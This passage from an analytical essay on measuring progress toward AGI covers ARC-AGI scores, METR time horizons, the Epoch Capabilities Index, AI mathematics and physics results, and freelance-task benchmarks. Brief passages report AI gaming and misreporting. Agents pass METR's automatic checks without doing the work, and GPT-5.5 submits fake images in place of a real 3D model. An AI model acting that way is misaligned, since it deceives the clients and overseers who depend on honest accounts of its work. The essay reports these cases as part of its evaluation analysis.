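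On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By that December the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, at $2.20 per puzzle, while the winner of a public competition reached 24% at 20 cents, according to ARC Prize (2025). Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the year's main advance as a "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to each individual puzzle. That partly supports Chollet, because the gain came from a better way of searching for answers and not just from a bigger network. Scores then rose much faster, as ARC Prize's *Results* and its tests of the newest models record:

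| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | – | 100% |

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every frontier model scored under 1%. GPT-5.6 had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 but could do very little in the games. Some smaller models still show this gap. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grids in November 2026 and 2.6% on the games. Chollet's distinction therefore matters in practice, because a model can become very good at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle without becoming good at unfamiliar things in general. But the best models closed the gap between the grids and the games in about six months.

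### How much the setup explains

The two columns for ARC-AGI-3 come from different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness, which is the same for every company, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories so they still fit. With that change alone, Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

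Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticises the higher figure. The title goes too far, since no harness had brought earlier models close to this level, and even the standard score was eight times GPT-5.6's. In a dispute over GPT-5.6, Chollet had already accepted general settings that any customer can use, while ruling out software custom-made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard score still matters because ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, sets the stricter expectation that a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down.

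Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions to take in what order. With the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that people would remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. However, the 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, enough to pay people to attempt almost 1,500 games at ARC Prize's basic rate.

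Both LeCun and Marcus have argued that AI needs world models, and Astra's shorthand looks like one. Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that represent the world in explicit symbols, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he calls the result "extraordinarily" vindicating. He considers Astra a real advance, but he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Learning such rules is much easier than predicting traffic or how an angry customer will behave.

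### What the critics conclude now

Chollet has changed his view the most. After Astra's results, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). But ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI. It had already said, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It is now considering how to test open-ended invention and recursive self-improvement.

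A combined test of knowledge, coding and reading by the evaluator Artificial Analysis gives another reason for caution. Astra's average score was 61, the same as GPT-5.6's, despite its enormous gain in mastering new games.

Marcus's own test is a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would manage ten difficult tasks. In September 2026, Marcus knew of none that AI had completed. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, because some of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of general AI. But the bet predates the models in dispute, so Marcus did not change his standard in response to them. Forrester's complaint about difficulty is fairer, because most people would also fail the harder tasks, and nobody denies that they have general intelligence.

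LeCun has hardly changed his view. His October and November statements came after Astra's results, and he still thinks language models are the wrong starting point. His examples were robots and cars, which ARC-AGI does not test.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel's forecasts changed more than any of theirs. In June 2025 he saw a 50% chance that AI would be able to handle his company's taxes by 2028, and a 50% chance that by 2032 it would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. If progress stopped altogether, he expected existing models to eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs, because they could do many subtasks but could not get better at a job with experience.

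Two replies to that essay anticipated much of what followed. In one, someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* agreed that AI systems could not yet learn on the job but expected the research feedback loop to produce that ability by the end of 2028.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether anything was missing. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. On this view, AI is just worse than people at judging its own work and at learning a lot from each attempt, and both can improve gradually. He added that a human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If AI ever learned as efficiently as people do, that much computation would make it vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt therefore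 expected companies to automate AI research before they matched human learning.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still doubted that a human-like learner was close. He asked why, if one was, companies were spending so much to train individual skills into their models, since such a learner would pick up the skills by itself. He described himself as moderately pessimistic about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term.

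By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI's progress in mathematics had done much to persuade him. Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and within three years they were settling problems that experts had worked on for decades. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence these systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and often value a proof mainly for the ideas it leads to, whereas an AI company wants a recipe that improves training, even if no one understands why it works.

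His example is the transformer. Several researchers had worked on attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the whole design two years earlier. It required the persistence to combine existing ideas and try them, which AI has plenty of.

Patel still complains that AI can't learn on the job. He changed his mind because he came to think that AI could do the research needed to fix this, which is very close to the reply he received in 2025. His forecast could fail if human-like learning needs a new question and not just a tireless search through known ideas. Ord's objection would then apply to AI research as well, and AI could lack this ability for much longer.

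### The argument that AI is already general

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published a comment in *Nature* arguing that general AI already exists. They work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and had discussed the question for a year, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. They begin with Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine can pass as human in a written conversation. They think Turing would accept that present systems are intelligent.

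The authors next argue that the best current systems, unlike AlphaGo, do many of the clever things people do, in many fields. People make mistakes, forget things and know nothing about most subjects, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A failing that would not disqualify a person, they say, should not disqualify a machine, and a machine need not be intelligent in a human way. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, once people clear away these confusions, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

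The argument is strongest against anyone who demands perfection. It is weaker against an objection in *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, that the authors treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as the same thing. In ordinary use, every healthy adult has general intelligence. AGI, however, has come to mean a system that can do most or all human work, which no single adult can do. A system could be generally intelligent in the ordinary sense and still fall far short of AGI.

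Another objection is that the authors treat people and language models as black boxes and compare only their outputs. Our concept of intelligence comes from people, and nobody fully understands how human intelligence works, while engineers built language models and know that they predict tokens. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether the models are intelligent, because people would be no less intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain.

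ARC-AGI-3, released one month after the comment, raises a more practical difficulty. Every frontier model scored under 1% on its games, which members of the public could solve without training. Even by a generous standard, general intelligence surely includes working out an unfamiliar situation. The comment's conclusion is easier to defend for the models of late 2026 than for the ones it discussed.

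### Scoring intelligence one ability at a time

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of colleagues had tried to avoid a yes-or-no verdict. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), published that October, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human intelligence tests. There are ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI:

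| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

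The total rose 30 points in under two and a half years, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. But three of the ten scores did not change, including the one for storing new memories, which stayed at zero. Patel's saxophone problem is about this same inability. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer models would do better at on-the-spot reasoning, though a full score for that ability would add only three points to GPT-5's total.

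Equal weights also make the total hard to interpret. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in storing memories would get 90%, although it would start each day with no memory of its earlier work. The individual scores are therefore more useful than the total.

The two groups of academics draw opposite conclusions from the same zero. Some people with brain injuries can no longer form lasting memories, but they can still talk, reason and solve problems, and doctors do not say they have lost their general intelligence. By the standard of the *Nature* comment, a model with the same deficit could qualify as generally intelligent. However, those patients usually cannot hold an ordinary job, because they can't remember what a colleague told them yesterday. Good notes help them, as they help Astra, and companies are already building software that keeps notes for their models. If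 better notes are enough for most jobs, AI could meet the economic definitions of AGI while still scoring zero on that line of the table.

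## Whether AI progress has sped up

Test scores can give a false impression of speed, because a percentage point does not always represent the same amount of progress. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models took seven months to go from 3% to 37.6% and another seven to reach 92.5%. They gained more points in the second period (55, up from 35), but the odds of solving a puzzle (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about twentyfold in both, so by that measure the pace hardly changed.

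### Why 2% to 4% can be a large step

A hard test usually contains problems of very different difficulty. When a model solves 2% of them, nearly all the rest are far beyond it, and it has to improve a lot to solve another 2%. When it solves half, many of the others are only just out of reach, so a small improvement adds many points. Near the top, only the hardest problems are left. Researchers often describe this pattern with a logistic curve:

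p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the score and x is the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the test. If x starts at −4 and rises by one unit a year, the yearly scores are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Ability rises at a constant rate, but progress would seem to be speeding up to someone who saw only the first five scores and slowing down to someone who saw only the last five.

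On this curve, going from 2% to 4% takes 0.71 units of ability and going from 10% to 20% takes 0.81, so the two-point gain is almost as large a step as the ten-point gain. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling covers the same distance, the two steps are equal. That scale is only useful for low scores, because going from 50% to 100% is also one doubling, even though it requires eliminating every mistake.

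A single test can't show a long trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. To compare the pace in 2026 with that in 2023, researchers need a scale with no maximum score. The two most widely used are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

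### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

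An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, where the agent passed the automatic check without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)ᵏ

A task takes a person time t, the agent succeeds with probability p, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds of success are even, so H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because an 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which the agent reaches only on shorter tasks.

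A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is also an average, so an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

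Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

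Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled in about two months, while the 80% horizon grew by only four minutes. Opus 4.6 was much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. The 50% figures suggest that AI is advancing rapidly and the 80% figures suggest that it isn't, but the confidence intervals are too wide to settle the question.

By May 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. That month METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

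### Shorter doubling times

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by more hours each time, but on a logarithmic scale its pace is constant. Progress has sped up only if the doubling time has shortened.

AI progress seems to have sped up. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically (3.3-fold growth a year), 185 days in 2024 (3.9-fold) and 135 days in 2025 (6.5-fold). Estimates from early 2026, including the one Kokotajlo used in April, were around four months (8-fold).

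However, estimates for a single year depend on a handful of models. METR suggested that the doubling time might already have fallen to four months in 2024, but Greenblatt later estimated six months for that year.

### Extending the line to a month of work

To see what the trend would imply, suppose that a working month is 167 hours and that the 80% horizon keeps doubling from its level in May 2026. The number of doublings needed is:

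log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75

That takes 23 months if each doubling takes four months, and 40 months if each takes seven. The same calculation gives dates for other lengths of task:

| Task length at 80% success | Doublings needed | Date if the horizon doubles every four months | Date if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day (8 hours) | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| A month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
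| A year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | December 2029 | September 2032 |

Errors in the doubling time matter most for distant targets because they repeat with every doubling. The dates also depend on the success rate required. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, AI would reach a month of work in May 2027, almost a year earlier than at 80%. Many employers would want a success rate well above 80%, but METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar over the long run.

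METR tested several curves on models released up to March 2025, and exponential growth fitted much better than either linear growth in hours or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But that test came before most of the recent speed-up. METR also sees no sign of the slowdown that would come before a ceiling, but this doesn't settle whether exponential growth will continue, because a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential early on.

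The table gives no date for general AI because nobody has established what horizon either general AI or an Automated Coder would need. Even for programming jobs, METR rejects the idea that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could replace an employee for a full day's work. METR's tasks come with all the necessary information, as they would for a new employee or a contractor, while an experienced employee relies on months of earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. Most jobs also involve other people and have no test that a computer can score. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that people have nonetheless used the chart as evidence that general AI is near, and that company bosses have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments.

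### How far to trust the chart

The biggest problem with the chart in 2026 was a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, it acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR more often has to guess how long humans take on long tasks. If a model solves nearly everything, the curve has few failures to fit and a 20-hour horizon is hard to distinguish from a 60-hour one, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

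METR responded by adding harder tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, includes tasks far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The update's full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

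Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual horizons. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is half as long, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At a four-month doubling time, that would move the date when the horizon reaches a month of work by about five months. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

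Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons of early and late doublings, but it does not explain the recent speed-up. OpenAI's o3 already had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in the spring of 2025, so later models were past the two-to-30-minute range, and the correction, if anything, makes their progress more impressive.

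Many critics object that the tasks are nearly all software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the pattern held elsewhere, including in self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. The horizon also grew exponentially in other fields, but its length varied greatly, and much of the data was less reliable than METR's own. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundredth as long as in software but also doubles every four months, that field is only 27 months behind.

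METR's November update gives a reason not to assume that the software trend applies to work that calls for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single point in time, so they do not show how fast AI is improving at such work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. Because METR has not measured every new model, some forecasters estimate a model's horizon from its ECI score. Naam finds that, at 80% success, these estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models can handle in practice, and 41 times as long for Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and the horizon doubled every four months, each date in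 the table would come about 20 months later. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that the horizon for real research work is doubling more slowly than in the chart.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI is a useful check because it measures progress without using human time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, describes how to place models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Suppose model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show which model is stronger and by how much. With that known, B's result on test 3 shows how difficult test 3 would be for A. With enough overlapping results, a computer can estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test at once, using a version of the logistic curve:

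score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best match the known scores. The curve corrects for points being harder to gain at the bottom and top of a test, so going from 2% to 4% on a very hard test can count the same as a much larger gain on an easier one.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Google DeepMind funded the original work, and its researchers took part. Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt" at combining benchmarks.

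The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, up from six points a year for the older type of model. The newer "reasoning models", beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, rely on reinforcement learning and write out long chains of reasoning.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. A gain of that size usually takes about four months. Extending the trend that Epoch AI had fitted to data from the start of September gives about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between 164.5 and 174.1. Fable 5.2's score was at the very top of that range.

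### Epoch AI's case that progress accelerated in 2024

A first analysis by Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement on the ECI rose by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. But a bent line almost always fits past data better than a straight one, because it can also fit some of the random variation. The case for a speed-up is convincing only if the bent line also predicts data that wasn't used to fit it.

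Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to only the data up to a certain date and measured how well each predicted the next six months. They then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. They used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

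On the first three, a single straight line made clearly worse predictions than curves that allow for acceleration. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the analysis gives good evidence that progress sped up but does not show whether it sped up once or is speeding up continuously. A forecast for 2030 depends heavily on which of these is true.

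The WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

### A one-time gain, a change of scale or chance

Reasoning training gave AI a large one-time boost, but progress has also been faster since then. The two ECI trend lines are almost five points apart in September 2024, so the first reasoning models brought the equivalent of about nine months of progress at the old rate all at once. If progress had then returned to six points a year, the best model in November 2026 would score about 150, but it scores 174.

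A temporary gain can also arrive gradually. If companies at first used only a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, they could increase that share much faster than they could build data centres. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of their computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total does, and progress might slow. Growth in the ECI had not slowed by November 2026, more than two years after the first reasoning models, but it could still slow later.

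Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for warming. Test scores can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. If so, there may be no definite answer to whether AI's overall ability has accelerated, because stretching one part of the scale could make an acceleration appear or disappear.

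Lewis is right that the ECI's points have no fixed meaning outside its tests. But the ECI and METR's horizon use very different units, so a distortion in one scale would not normally appear in the other in the same year. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they measured different skills. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The evidence therefore supports an acceleration in those fields, but does not show whether AI has also sped up at work that is harder to check.

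The series are also short. The ECI trend for reasoning models is based on 13 record-setting models and the older trend on ten. Many of the same models appear in METR's data, so the two measures are not independent. Scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain, and when Epoch AI left them out in its later analysis, its estimate of the old pace fell from eight points a year to six. But the acceleration remained when Epoch AI removed individual models and when it prepared the data in four different ways. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the change in 2024, though it could easily affect estimates of its size.

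Progress may have accelerated a second time in 2026, but chance is harder to rule out in this case. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 in June, so the record rose 11.5 points in five months, or roughly 28 points a year, twice the trend. Cotra reports that METR's separate assessment of Anthropic found a similar doubling on the company's internal version of the ECI. But the public figures rest on very few releases, and Fable 5's score could be off by three points in either direction. If its true score was 159.5, the rate falls to about 20 points a year, which is still faster than before but well short of double the trend.

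## Whether success on tests carries over to other work

Most of the evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. People disagree about whether these gains carry over to other work. Some treat high scores as signs of general ability, because a model that learns to break down a problem, try an idea and catch its own mistakes can use those skills almost anywhere. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI presents faster, better performance on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, as a gain in "real knowledge-work tasks". Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tries out new models before their release, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, a definition that leaves out most whole jobs.

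Sceptics think the scores mainly reflect how developers train models. Because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can grade, a model can become excellent at those without improving much elsewhere. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares some of this training to teaching a student to pass one exam.

If the ability AI shows on tests is general, AI should also get better at work that no computer can grade as its test scores rise, perhaps after a delay. If the ability is narrow, the gap between its test scores and the quality of that work should keep growing.

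### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest results are in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every "non-trivial" zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians define this function by extending the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers. Its zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a known formula.

In October an OpenAI model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). That limits the error in the estimated number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly the square root of x. For primes below 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, those limits are about 100 trillion and about 100 million, respectively.

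On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's internal Claude models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People only have to check that the statement at the top of a Lean proof is the right one. For the October result, that statement was nine lines long.

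*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, because famous problems might be a misleading sample. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how difficult it is, but it leaves little room to select problems that happen to suit AI. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

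These counts do not include the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them in October. It lists 63% of those as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it received. A 6% success rate would be useless in accounting, but it is extraordinary for open problems in mathematics, partly because failed attempts cost so little. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a typical result took between $100 and $1,000 of computation. Automatic checking can also discard many bad proofs before a person reads them, whereas in most jobs someone has to find each mistake by hand.

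### Originality, and the choice of problems

The proofs are also evidence about whether AI can have new ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, though human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks. After the October release, the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his, borrowed from ergodic theory, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

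Opinions of the October result on the zeta function are less favorable. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict on its originality, "nothing much", since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This criticism suggests that AI's originality so far consists mostly of combining known ideas that nobody had put together. It does not show that AI lacks originality, because mathematicians make a lot of progress in this way.

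People still chose nearly all of the problems AI has solved, so these successes don't show whether AI could find good new problems itself. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, points out that anyone can generate endless open questions, such as the value of some very distant digit of pi, but that most of them would teach nobody anything. He worries that AI is using up the good problems faster than people can find new ones.

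Some mathematicians also deny that proofs are the main purpose of their work. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls proofs a residue of the work, whose real product is human understanding. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 would do new things with them, some of them practical. If he is right, the results will matter outside mathematics only after people, or further AI systems, have done a different kind of work.

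### Fifty physics calculations

In physics, researchers have tried to measure how well AI does an ordinary part of a scientist's job. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished problems that were relevant to current research and had answers nobody could guess. Many contributors changed the conditions of a calculation from one of their own recent papers. In one problem, the agent had to adapt a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four and then solve the new equations numerically. The work took one of the original authors about a day, and the team estimates that other experts would have needed several days.

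GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of about $2.30 each. The team had first marked several more answers wrong, but in each case the expert's own solution contained a subtle error. Without web access, Astra still solved 46, which suggests that it has memorised a large part of the research literature. That is a big advantage in physics, because physicists publish their methods, but it helps less in a job where colleagues haven't written down much of the necessary knowledge.

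The team asked for the hardest problems its contributors could think of and kept those that AI could solve, so the set was not chosen to make AI look good or bad. But the problems are "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result with known techniques. Before that work can start, physicists have to decide what is worth asking and turn it into something they can calculate. In the team's experience, current agents are poor at choosing problems and struggle to switch to an easier but equally interesting question when they get stuck. The team presents this as an impression and has not measured it.

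Grading only the final answer can also hide gaps in the reasoning. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded each part of an answer separately, on 43 problems that change the assumptions behind a published theory. Without outside tools, five models solved between 19% and 74% of these problems. With tools, four of the five completed more problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The two studies used different problems, so grading is only one possible reason for the lower scores.

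### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The projects were worth over $144,000 in total, an average of about $600 each.

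An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human reviewers compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan reports that the Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI reviewer, but it overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the model itself.

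| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the latest figure, about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months. This is the best evidence that models are also improving at work that a computer cannot grade.

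Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July round, a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times the limit for other models. A business could use the same methods, so the gain is real, but it reflects the whole system and not just the model.

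A rough calculation shows why such a rise might have little economic effect at first. Suppose a client tries an AI costing $150 on every $600 project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. At a 16.1% success rate, the average project costs $653, which is more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At 41.3%, it costs $502. The AI saves money only above a 25% success rate, and the real threshold is higher because the client has to spend time checking the work. A score can therefore rise from 2.5% to almost 25% without giving this client a reason to use the AI.

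### Ordinary work at a research organisation

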